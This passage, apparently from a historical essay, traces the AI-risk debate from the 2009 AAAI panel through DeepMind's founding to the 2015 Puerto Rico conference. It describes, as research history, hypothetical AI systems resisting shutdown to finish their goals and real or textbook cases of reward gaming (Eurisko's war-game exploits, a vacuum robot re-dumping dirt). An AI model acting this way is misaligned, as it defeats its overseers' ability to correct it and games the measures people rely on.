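Kurzweil was also an odd choice to represent frightening ideas, since he had tried to reassure people. He wrote that AI would be "intimately embedded in our bodies and brains" and would reflect our values "because it will be us". A year after the panel reported, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard wrote *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* to answer such calming voices, including both Kurzweil and the panel.

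### The reasons for doubt

Khatchadourian, who later interviewed several members, gives the reasons missing from the report. Nobody fully understood what intelligence is, so nobody could say whether a machine's intelligence would rise rapidly or what its limit would be. A program that rewrote itself might accidentally cripple itself, and no programmer had written one that could improve itself substantially. A machine might also need to acquire knowledge through experience, which takes time however good its software is.

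The point about experience is the best of these. Suppose that each new generation of machines takes four weeks to design and twelve weeks to build and test. If the new machines design ten times faster than the old ones, the cycle shrinks from sixteen weeks to a little over twelve, and even instant design could not bring it below twelve. Progress would speed up, but it would not explode unless the machines also shortened the building and testing. Hanson had used a similar argument against Yudkowsky in 2008. This limit would give people more time to notice that something is going wrong, but machines could still surpass them and might be hard to control.

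The other reasons are weaker. If nobody understands intelligence, its upper limit might be just above human level or far above it. The absence of self-improving programs at the time was weak evidence of what later programs could do.

A reader of the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's blog tried to prove that no machine can build its superior. The reader argued that if machine A can build machine B, then A could in principle simulate B step by step and get the same results, so B cannot do anything that A cannot. The reader recognized that this ignores speed. People designed computers that can count to a billion in about a second, while a person counting one number a second would need nearly 32 years. A machine that did a century of human research in a week would be superior in every way that mattered to Good.

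The argument about timing probably persuaded more researchers than any of this. Oren Etzioni, a member of the panel, said in 2015 that much of his disagreement with Bostrom was about time scales. He thought nobody responsible would expect anything remotely like AI within five to ten years, though most computer scientists saw no reason why it should not happen in a million. He had once written a brief paper on the philosophical questions, and had decided that the problem was too remote to think about productively. This argument has merit, because people who prepare too early for an unfamiliar technology may prepare for the wrong one.

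It depends on how remote the problem is, however, and a long record of disappointment is weaker evidence about that than it seems. A crude rule, which goes back to the mathematician Laplace, applies when we know only that something has not happened in *n* years. The chance that it will not happen in the next *m* years is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). In 2009 AI was 53 years old, counting from the Dartmouth summer project, so the chance of another fifty years without human-level AI was 54/104, or about 52 per cent. By this rule, that chance would reach 99 per cent only after almost 5,000 years of failure. The panel's members knew far more than the rule takes into account, above all how little their programs could do. But their confidence rested on a judgement about how hard the remaining problems were, and AI researchers had often been wrong about that, usually by expecting success too soon.

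### McAllester's dissent

McAllester led the group that examined the intelligence explosion, and he thought the idea deserved to be taken seriously. He told Khatchadourian that he was uncomfortable claiming 99 per cent certainty that people were safe for fifty years, because it felt to him like "hubris". This modest position is compatible with believing that self-improving machines probably won't arrive in that time and would probably do no harm if they did. For example, if they have a 10 per cent chance of arriving within fifty years, and a 20 per cent chance of causing disaster if they do, the chance of safety is only 98 per cent.

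McAllester's own expectations went further. Fortnow, who knew him, reported them in *The Singularity* (2009). McAllester would not commit to a date, but he said machines could outthink people within a couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually. He expected two milestones. One was "operational sentience", when people could easily converse with computers, as they have been able to since the early 2020s. He thought people would notice it first in automated help systems that were actually helpful. The other was the "AI chain reaction", in which a computer improves itself and the improved version does the same. He thought computers would need the chain reaction before they could do everything people can.

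His argument assumes that human beings are a kind of computer. Fortnow disagreed, and wrote that people think in ways computers never can and that there would never be a Singularity. When readers asked him what people could do that a computer could not, the discussion produced no clear answer. One reader compared him to the nineteenth-century chemists who believed that nobody could make organic compounds in a laboratory.

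*AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes a newspaper report in which McAllester calls the chain reaction inevitable and an "incredibly dangerous scenario". But he did not share Yudkowsky's view that the builders would have to get everything right at the first attempt. He later argued on his blog that the early stages of general AI would be safe, and that researchers could use them to test ways of keeping more powerful systems friendly.

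None of this appears in the interim report, which describes the scepticism as "overall" and attributes requests for better definitions to unnamed members. The computer scientist Barbara Grosz, another member, was more open about the division. Her *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, slides from 2015 that summarise the panel's findings, listed differences of opinion within the AI community about loss of control and about utopian and dystopian futures. McAllester's colleagues could hardly dismiss him as an outsider, because he had more than a hundred publications and had influenced the algorithms behind the chess computer Deep Blue.

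### Cranks and believers

In slides that also describe how opinion changed over the next five years, Selman recalled that the warnings "came from outside AI" and that the panel had found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". He told Khatchadourian that the prevailing attitude had been that the subject was interesting but academic, and that it was not going to happen. According to the interim report, some members believed that the study was taking place amid "a perception of urgency by non-experts". The report cited Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of the same name as an example.

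Bostrom understood the reaction. He said the subject had traditionally belonged to cranks: the popular media, science fiction, or some retired physicist who could no longer do serious work and so wrote a popular book. Academics stayed away because they did not want to be confused with "flaky, crackpot type of things". The name of Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute, made matters worse. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, a sympathiser who discovered the institute in 2006 recalls being embarrassed to mention it because the word "Singularity" set off "insanity alarms" in listeners.

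A busy scientist has to ignore most of the strange claims that reach him, and a claimant's reputation is a reasonable guide to which ones. Yudkowsky had predicted nanotechnology by 2010 and had few academic credentials, so a stranger had little reason to take his word. But a poor reputation is only a reason to disregard someone's testimony. It does not make his claim less likely than if he had never spoken, and it does not affect an argument that other people can check. The 25 experts AAAI gathered had months to examine the question, so they did not need to rely on reputation. The arguments about experience and timing deserved a place in the report. The remarks about novels, films and non-experts explain why the members were irritated, but they are not evidence that the danger was small.

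Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and writer at Microsoft, thought there was nothing to debate. "This is not an honest conversation," he told Khatchadourian. He thought people believed they were discussing technology but were really seeking comfort in metaphysics. In his view, they had added an apocalypse to their faith, and it was bad manners to criticize anyone's religion.

These ideas do resemble religious ones. Bostrom wears a band around his ankle with the contact details of the company that will freeze his body when he dies, and an omnipotent machine that abolishes death is much like a god. Lanier's theory explains why these ideas attracted people who wanted to live forever, but it explains the fear of AI less well. Wiener and McAllester worried about control because of how programs work, and Yudkowsky began to fear superintelligence only when he lost his faith that it would be good.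 Lanier could answer that religions have always offered damnation as well as salvation. Even so, his theory concerns why people believe something, and a belief that comforts or thrills them may still be true. Sceptics can also use the theory as a polite excuse not to examine the argument.

### What would count as evidence

Horvitz's colleagues had built their reputations on systems that worked, and they published in journals and at conferences where other specialists reviewed their papers. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) announced their first public account of the panel, an hour-long session at one such conference in Pasadena on 15 July. The transhumanists had met on a mailing list and wrote largely for blogs and their own journals. Khatchadourian observes that because the dispute took place mostly on blogs and in the popular press, each side usually appeared in caricature.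 From experience, the researchers knew a great deal about what the next robot would be able to do, but much less about a machine cleverer than its designers, because nobody had any experience with one.

The two groups could agree on what existing computers could do and still disagree about the future. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that debates about whether general AI will transform society are mainly philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, and only secondarily about the technology itself. The 2009 disagreement fits this description. The panel expected fifty years of modest progress in one field to continue at a similar pace, while Good's admirers thought a machine able to design machines would break the pattern.

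When people asked Etzioni whether he might be wrong, he answered, "I am a scientist. Show me the evidence." Bostrom thought past cases could not supply that evidence, because nobody would survive extinction to record how often it happens, so he relied on probability theory and abstract reasoning. Each could fairly object to the other's approach, since a demonstration of uncontrollable superintelligence would come too late, and errors in reasoning without experiments might never be found. Research on weaker systems could have partly satisfied both men, and the panel's request for work on verification was a step towards such research.

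Horvitz wanted these questions to stay under study, and in 2014 he persuaded Stanford University to host a study of AI's effects on society that is meant to last a century. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) included the loss of control among its topics and asked what research would help people understand an intelligence explosion. He wrote that anxieties need attention "even if they are unwarranted", partly because they might lead to a shutdown of valuable research. He also thought that the harm from delays in using AI, which were already causing deaths in medicine, would probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people had raised. Max More had weighed the harm of holding back in much the same way in his Proactionary Principle.

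## The Singularity Summits and the founding of DeepMind, 2006–2014

Sebastian Thrun, who later served on the AAAI panel, spoke at the first Singularity Summit on 13 May 2006, when he directed Stanford's AI laboratory. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Drexler and Kurzweil, whose ideas the panel would doubt, also spoke there. The Summit became the Singularity Institute's annual conference. At the 2010 Summit, the founders of DeepMind, the earliest of the present wave of AI companies, met their first major investor.

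### Believers and guests

According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the institute founded the conference with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. However, the organiser Tyler Emerson wrote to the blog Fight Aging! to correct its post *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, explaining that the 2006 event belonged to Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program. The institute was only a co-sponsor, along with Kurzweil's website and the Stanford Transhumanist Association. Emerson added that Thiel had become involved partly because Yudkowsky's work impressed him.

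Admission was free in 2006, and *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (michaelroyames, 2006), an events listing, gave the seating as about 1,800. By August 2011 the Singularity Institute reported that about 1,000 people attended each Summit (MIRI later put it at over 800) and that the event was beginning to make a profit. The institute also hoped to find corporate sponsors and recruit researchers there.

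Several established AI researchers accepted invitations over the years, including Peter Norvig, director of research at Google and co-author of the field's standard textbook, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks of MIT. Attending did not mean that they agreed with the institute. In *Is the singularity near?* (2006), a blogger who described the first Summit recalled that Thrun talked mostly about Stanley, his laboratory's driverless car, and said little about the Singularity. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter engaged with the idea more directly in a talk called "Trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario", and the blogger counted him among the idea's less hostile sceptics.

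The programme also covered the dangers. The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* includes Bostrom's 2006 talk on AI and existential risks, and one in which Max More asked whether superintelligence would come with "superwisdom". Bostrom spoke on the same day as Kurzweil, who was more hopeful.

This mixture was useful to the institute. Its *Strategic Plan* observed that prestigious past speakers made it easier to attract more, and credited some speakers, including the philosopher David Chalmers, with important later work on the subject. In the same document, Vassar quoted Jaron Lanier as evidence that the Singularity had "tremendous currency in Silicon Valley". Lanier thought the whole subject was a religion, but his remark was still useful for fundraising.

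### Legg's definition of intelligence, and his fears

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, had known this circle for years. Around 2000 he worked in New York for Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wanted to build a complete mind when most of the field worked on narrow problems. Legg helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. He then took a doctorate under Marcus Hutter, a theorist of ideal intelligent agents, and finished his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008. He also won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

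Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which might be a game or a whole simulated world. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about a millionth. An agent therefore gains most from doing well in simple environments, but needs to do well in many to score highly. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program.

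The definition puts no moral restriction on the rewards. An agent rewarded for spreading diseases could score the same as one rewarded for curing them. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's view that intelligence can serve almost any goal, and it explains how someone could work towards a superintelligence without expecting it to be kind.

In an e-mail interview around 2011, Legg gave even odds that human-level AI would exist by 2028, and a 10 per cent chance by 2018, assuming that no war or disaster interrupted progress. When asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he said he didn't know. He put the chance of extinction within a year or so of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted that anyone had a good estimate.

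Legg was asked about badly made AI, so his range is not a forecast for AI in general. If there were a one-in-ten chance of building AI badly, and well-made AI were harmless, the overall risk would be between 0.5 and 5 per cent. Even that is far higher than the 0.01 per cent chance that Nils Nilsson, a veteran AI researcher at Stanford, gave to AI causing human extinction this century. Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, narrowly ahead of an engineered disease.

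Yudkowsky had decided in 2002 not to build anything until he knew it was safe. Legg disagreed with this approach. Asked whether researchers should first prove that an AI would be friendly, he called this a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level machine would work, and he thought that an abstract analysis of its safety would be "very shaky" until they did. One reader objected that people can study a range of designs and establish which are safe before building any. That works if theory can distinguish the safe designs from the dangerous ones, which Legg doubted. Someone with his view could fear AGI and still found a company to build it, because he expected to learn how to control AGI by building it.

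### Finding the money

One of Legg's co-founders was Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy who had run a computer-games studio and then studied neuroscience. The other, Mustafa Suleyman, was more interested in immediate problems, such as nurses' need for better pagers, which he learned about by talking to them.

They founded DeepMind in London in 2010. The usual investors were unlikely to finance a company whose product was general intelligence, but the Summit helped, according to *Book Review*, a post on the blog Millicosm about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*. Legg took Hassabis there and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel, one of the institute's donors.

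Hassabis had prepared for a year. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked to him about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, which have the same nominal value. Thiel agreed to see all three founders the next day. According to Business Insider, citing The New York Times, Thiel later invested about $2.25 million, DeepMind's first significant funding.

Accounts of DeepMind's origins often name Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype, alongside Thiel. Tallinn corrected one in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, pointing out that he had missed the first round of investment. His fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. Tallinn openly feared what such companies might produce. *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, reports that he told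 a conference in Copenhagen that AI superior to humans was coming soon and might wipe them out.

Thiel's motives were different. *Book review*, a LessWrong post also about Mallaby's history, says he invested partly because he liked contrarian positions. By late 2012 he had decided not to invest more, because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer found the second reason bizarre, since general AI was hardly a mainstream aim then.

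Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", Mallaby writes, but he shared the belief that AI would be safest if a single project led the way. He imagined gathering an elite group of scientists in a secluded research centre, rather like the Manhattan Project. He later adopted some of the crowd's language. By August 2026, when he handed over day-to-day control of the laboratory, he had declared that people were "standing in the foothills of the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

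### Atari games and the sale to Google

The interviewer had also asked Legg which milestone would convince him that human-level AI was close. Legg suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from what it saw and transfer its understanding from one game to another. In December 2013, DeepMind presented a program that did part of this.

The program received the screen image from an old Atari console and the change in the score, but not the rules. For each possible move, it estimated the total score it could expect from then on. After making a move, it adjusted that estimate towards the points it had just won plus its highest estimate for any move on the next screen, with the latter reduced slightly because later points count for less. If the reduction is 1 per cent a step, a one-point brick broken 50 steps later in *Breakout* adds 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6, to the value of the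 present move. After enough games, the program could learn to move its bat towards the ball long before doing so earned any points.

DeepMind's researchers tested the same design on seven games. It beat earlier programs on six of them and an expert human player on three. But they trained a separate copy for each game, so learning *Breakout* did not help a program play *Space Invaders*. The result met Legg's condition about learning from the screen but not the one about transfer, and seven games is not a very wide range. It was still a striking step towards his definition of intelligence, because one method earned rewards in several environments without being programmed for any of them. It also illustrated Wiener's worry in a small and harmless way, since the program would use any strategy that raised the score, including ones its designers had not thought of.

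By then Hassabis was spending half his time raising money, and he hated it. Elon Musk, who owned a small stake in DeepMind, had boasted about the company to Google co-founder Larry Page, which may have prompted Google's interest. Musk tried to buy DeepMind himself. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg did not see AI as more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Google could credibly promise enough computing power, and it bought DeepMind in 2014.

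Hassabis bargained for autonomy as well as money. He wanted an oversight committee to ensure people used the technology safely and ethically, and Suleyman pressed Google hardest for one. Hassabis invited Musk to join. The committee met at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, also attended. In 2015 Musk helped to found a rival laboratory, OpenAI, and Hassabis believed Musk and Hoffman had used what they heard at the meeting to double-cross him.

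Millicosm's *Book Review* judges the plan "a complete failure" because DeepMind no longer has an oversight committee, Google has fully absorbed it, and it sells military technology to the government. This is a blogger's harsh verdict, but the outcome is not surprising. DeepMind had sold itself largely to obtain computing power, and once it depended on Google for that, it had little left to bargain with.

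### Caution or a race?

The Summits' clearest contribution to DeepMind was helping it find an investor. A generous reading also credits them with helping to put people who took extinction seriously in charge of a leading laboratory. Legg is the best evidence for this. In 2011 he named AI as the century's greatest danger, which few AI researchers of his standing would have done. But he did not learn his caution at the 2010 Summit, because he had already asked in the last chapter of his thesis whether building intelligent machines was a good idea. Some of DeepMind's caution also came from outside the Singularity Institute's circle. Suleyman, who wanted the ethics board most, had never been a believer in superintelligence.

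Critics within the AI-safety community conclude the opposite, that people who feared AI funded the companies that raced to build it. They cite the early investments in DeepMind and the $30 million that Open Philanthropy, the funder Karnofsky helped to lead, granted to OpenAI in 2017. In their view, Thiel's money kept DeepMind going until Google bought it, the purchase alarmed Musk, and his alarm led to the founding of OpenAI. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, partly because of a false rumour that a competitor was about to release something similar, and five months later Hassabis told Mallaby that this was "wartime".

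The claim about money is the weaker part of this charge. Thiel's $2.25 million may have been decisive for a new company in London, but much of the race had other causes. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory in Toronto built AlexNet, an image-recognition program that set large companies competing for the few people who understood neural networks. Hinton did not need the Summits to motivate him. When Bostrom asked him why he continued research that he thought governments would use to terrorise people, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". If DeepMind had not existed, Google and Facebook would probably have bought other laboratories, perhaps a few years later.

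A few years could matter, however. If DeepMind's early start and the rivalry it provoked brought powerful AI forward by two years, and each year of preparation would have cut the risk by one percentage point, then DeepMind's caution had to cut it by more than two points to lower the risk overall. Nobody has measured either effect. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. LessWrong's *Book review* disagrees, citing nuclear treaties between countries more hostile than the United States and China are now.

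The critics have a stronger case about motive. Yudkowsky had argued for years that whoever built the first superintelligence would decide everyone's future. Someone who believes this has a reason to be careful, but also a reason to get there before anyone less careful. Page thought it "speciesist" to worry about machines replacing humanity, so Musk had grounds for distrusting Google with DeepMind, and he responded by helping to start another laboratory. Hassabis's plan for a single project could work only if people such as Musk were willing to leave the project to him. Legg had foreseen a similar danger in 2011, when he said that awareness of the risk was too low but that raising it "could well be a double edged sword", because companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

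## The Puerto Rico conference of 2015 and the change among AI researchers

In January 2015 Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel, helped to organise a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. In 2009 they had discussed the intelligence explosion without any of its best-known advocates present, but in Puerto Rico Vinge, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all took part in a session on it, where Selman also spoke. Between the two meetings, AI had improved faster than most researchers expected, and Bostrom had published a bestseller about where it might lead.

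### Machines that could see

In his talk, Selman explained why a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. The main reason was that machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years. Researchers had written programs for planning, reasoning and search assuming that another system would supply a description of the program's surroundings, but no system could do that well. Selman said that even Stanley, Thrun's driverless car, had driven "blind" in 2005. Once a program could recognise objects through a camera, engineers could connect it to decades of older work on planning and reasoning, so this one advance raised expectations for the whole field.

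The advance came from deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, to find patterns in data. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, and many researchers had given up on them. The networks needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power, which became available from about 2010, partly because of cheap processors made for video games. Khatchadourian reports that people misidentify about 5 per cent of the photographs in a standard test called ImageNet, and that by 2015 Google's network misidentified 4.8 per cent.

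Selman took this success as evidence for Moravec's "hardware hypothesis", roughly the idea that slow computers had been the main obstacle to machine intelligence. Selman, a co-chair of the AAAI panel, was now citing an old ally of the transhumanists, the roboticist who had looked forward to machines as our children.

The panel's confidence had depended on its judgement of how hard the remaining problems were, and deep learning showed how unreliable such judgements could be. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at MIT, said that describing the content of an image would be among the most challenging things a machine could do. He expected it to take at least twenty years of basic research. A month later Google announced a network that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio told Khatchadourian that the network only associated objects with words and did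 not understand what it saw. He may have been right about that, but he had been wrong about how long it would take machines to describe images.

Tom Mitchell, who had served on the panel, had also become less sure that anything essential was missing. He said AI is very far off if the brain is a collection of a million separate tricks, because researchers have found few of them, but they might be close if it runs on a couple of dozen general mechanisms. Computer vision had not needed a million tricks, and Mitchell no longer sensed the "gaping holes" he remembered from 25 years before.

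Selman still saw serious obstacles in language and common sense. He gave the sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam" and asked what was made of Styrofoam. People know it must be the table, because a Styrofoam ball would bounce off. Within a decade, large language models could answer such questions.

### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

At the time of the AAAI panel, Bostrom was working on a book about existential risks in general. The chapter on AI kept growing until he moved it to a separate file, and in 2014 he published it as *Superintelligence*.

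The book's main argument is that a machine could be dangerous without being hostile. A very capable system with a harmless goal, such as winning a game, will usually do better if it has more resources and better technology, and if nobody can switch it off. It therefore has a reason to seek these things, whatever its goal is, and it will take people into account only as far as that goal requires. Bostrom used the term "control problem" for the problem of making such a system do what people want, and he feared that solving it would take longer than building the machine. The book opens with a fable in which some sparrows decide to raise an owl as a helper, and put off working out how to tame it until they have found an egg.

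One of his examples was a real program, Eurisko. In 1981 it learned a naval war game by playing ten thousand matches, then won a national tournament with thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them expendable. The organisers changed the rules, but the next year it won again by sinking its own damaged ships. Nobody had told the program to protect the crews, and the rules did not reward doing so.

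Bostrom also argued that a machine that had taken decades to reach the level of a village idiot might reach that of a scientific genius soon afterwards, before anybody became alarmed, because the two human brains are almost identical. This is less convincing than the argument about goals, since similar brains may still differ a great deal in how hard they are for an engineer to match. Chess programs could beat ordinary amateurs in the late 1960s but took about thirty more years to beat the world champion.

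Most of the ideas in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had already occurred to Yudkowsky, Good or Wiener. Khatchadourian writes that Bostrom's contribution was to apply the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy collection of ideas from the margins of academic life. Bostrom wrote that many of his points were probably wrong, and added in an endnote that he did not know which ones. The philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit thought the book important. Elon Musk and Bill Gates both recommended it, and Musk wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

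Musk, Gates and the physicist Stephen Hawking had given similar warnings, but none of them was an AI researcher. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) made this point, then quoted several people who were. The first was Oren Etzioni, by then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, who objected that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". A chess program can play brilliantly while doing nothing but choosing moves. Etzioni was right that the two are different, but the distinction protects people only while nobody wants to give an intelligent program some autonomy, and DeepMind was already training programs to act.

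New institutions gave the subject more standing. Martin Rees, an astrophysicist and former president of the Royal Society, had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark led the Future of Life Institute, which began work in 2014. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype programmer who had invested in DeepMind, helped found both. The fame of such supporters was not evidence about AI, but a professor who feared being taken for a crank could now appear beside some of the best-known scientists in Britain and America.

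### Russell's comparison with nuclear physics

The most influential supporter within the field was Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig. Many of the people who dismissed Bostrom had taught or learned from that book.

Russell admitted that AI still needed several breakthroughs, but said that breakthroughs "can happen overnight". He liked to illustrate this to his colleagues with a story from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had helped to show how much energy atoms contain, said that anyone who hoped to get power from them was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard was irritated to read this in the newspaper the next day, and on a walk he thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

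The story shows that the leading expert in a field can be wrong about what is possible in it, but not that AI was close. Szilard had the idea overnight, but he still needed an element that gives off more neutrons than it absorbs, and nobody knew of one until after the discovery of fission in 1938. The history of AI also has plenty of stories with the opposite lesson, such as Good's guess that an ultraintelligent machine would exist by 1978.

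Russell's case for research did not depend on a short timetable. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) compared it to home insurance, which is worth buying even though the house will probably not burn down. The research was worthwhile as long as the chance of building very capable AI was "non-negligible". Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI within fifty years, that it would then have a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that $10 million of research would reduce that danger by a thousandth. The research would lower the chance of extinction by one in 200,000. With 7.3 billion people alive, that would save 36,500 lives on average, at about $270 each. If human-level AI were ten times less likely, each life saved would still cost only about $2,700.

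The last of the three assumptions is the weakest. An insurance company pays if the house burns down, but research done decades before anyone knows how the machine will work may be useless. This was the stronger part of Etzioni's case for waiting.

Khatchadourian quotes another leading researcher, unnamed, who said he did not worry about AI for the same reason that he did not worry about "overpopulation on Mars". Press reports that year credited the remark to Andrew Ng, who had been a member of the AAAI panel. The comparison works if the danger would develop slowly and visibly, as overpopulation on Mars would, giving colonists decades to notice and respond. Bostrom feared that people would get no such warning about AI, so the comparison assumes he was wrong on the point in dispute.

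### The meeting and the letter

The conference ran from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Russell, Norvig, Horvitz, Selman and all three founders of DeepMind among the members of its organising committee. Tallinn helped pay for the conference. The organisers kept journalists out and asked participants not to repeat what others said without permission. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that somebody had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights.

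The programme had sessions on jobs, on how and when people might build human-level AI, and on law and ethics. The session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" came on the second full day, after lunch and a long break on the beach. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave talks, and Yudkowsky, Vinge and DeepMind's Shane Legg joined the panel. Tegmark said that by then people were ready to listen to each other.

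The participants produced an open letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported on 11 January that more than 70 people had signed it, including AAAI president Tom Dietterich. AAAI printed the letter in its magazine, where an editor's note to *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reported nearly 7,000 signatures. The total later passed 11,000.

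The signatories of the letter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reproduces, agreed to very little. They wrote that AI was progressing steadily, that its effects on society would grow and that its benefits could be huge. They therefore recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and explained that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Everyone who builds a machine wants that, so a designer of driverless cars who wanted fewer crashes could sign the same letter as Yudkowsky, who wanted humanity to survive. The letter does not use the words "superintelligence", "Singularity" or "extinction".

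This explains why Etzioni and Bostrom both signed. Geoffrey Hinton also signed, as did Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory. Even Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, wrote in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that human-level AI was luckily at least decades and possibly centuries away.

The letter's signatories were still asking for something new. They observed that for most of the field's history, researchers had worked on techniques that were "neutral with respect to purpose". For example, researchers could improve a search algorithm without considering what people would search for. The signatories wanted the purpose to become part of the research.

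They attached a list of research topics, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark expanded into their article. The article divides the technical work under four headings. Verification is about whether engineers built the system correctly, and validity is about whether they built the right system. Security is about keeping intruders out, and control is about whether people can still correct a system once it is running. A verification proof has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The system can still do harm if φ is false or if the designers wrote the wrong ψ.

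Russell and Norvig's textbook has an example of the second mistake. A robot vacuum cleaner earns a point for every gram of dirt it picks up. If there are 100 grams on the floor, it earns 100 points by cleaning the room once. It can earn 1,000 points by emptying its container on the carpet and starting again, for ten rounds in total, but the room ends up no cleaner. The designers should have rewarded a clean floor. The AAAI panel had recommended research on verification, and the new list gave validity equal importance.

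The article uses the same four headings for near-term systems and for machines that might surpass people in most tasks. A mistake in a robot vacuum cleaner's reward can ruin a carpet, but the same kind of mistake in a much more capable system might be impossible to correct. Russell and colleagues explain why under the heading "control". A machine that chooses whatever best completes its task will try to avoid being switched off, because that would stop it from finishing. They call a system without this tendency "corrigible", a term from a paper that Yudkowsky and three colleagues presented at an AAAI workshop in 2015. Yudkowsky, who had set out fifteen years earlier to build a superintelligence outside the universities, was now contributing a technical problem to a mainstream research programme.

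Some people had called the programme "anti-AI", a description that its authors "vigorously contest" in their conclusion.

### Musk's money

On 15 January Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research of the kind the letter recommended. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." Musk read more concern about safety into the letter than it expressed, but his money gave the researchers who had signed it a reason to work on safety.

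In March the Future of Life Institute (2015) reported about 300 applications requesting a total of about $100 million. Reviewers invited roughly the best quarter to submit full proposals. The winners were announced on 1 July. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) lists 37 teams sharing about $7 million, an average of some $190,000 each. About one application in eight was funded. Open Philanthropy had added $1,186,000 to Musk's money.

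The applications are weaker evidence of a change among researchers than Khatchadourian suggests. He saw them as a sign of the times, because researchers who might have mocked Musk asked him for grants instead. But academics routinely apply for money, and the terms of the grants were as broad as the letter's. One team planned to make AI systems explain their decisions, and another to study the effects of AI on the economy. Neither project requires a belief in superintelligence. Three teams worked on machines that learn what people want by watching them, which is useful for household robots and also bears directly on Bostrom's control problem. Only a few projects were openly about superintelligence, such as one at MIRI on keeping such systems aligned with human values.

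Who won the grants matters more than how many people applied. Dietterich won one to study how a learning system can detect that it is in a situation its designers never foresaw. Francesca Rossi, president of the main international AI conference, and Manuela Veloso, a former president of AAAI, also won grants. None of the three needed Musk's money to have a career, but all were willing to take it for work labeled AI safety.

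### What the polls measured

Both sides in the dispute claimed to speak for most researchers. In his book, Bostrom used a poll he had run with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013. Their paper, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), reports when respondents expected machines to be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median estimates were a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075.

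They had sent the questions to four groups: people at a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at two Oxford conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited living authors in AI. Of 549 people, 170 replied, or 31 per cent. The conferences supplied 115 of those replies, and Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted all of them. The most-cited authors supplied 29. The pooled median therefore tells us mainly what people thought who had already chosen to attend such events. The two groups that differ most are worth comparing:

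| | AGI conferences | Most-cited authors |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 72 of 111 | 29 of 100 |
| Median year for even odds of human-level machines | 2040 | 2050 |
| Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that | 90% | 50% |
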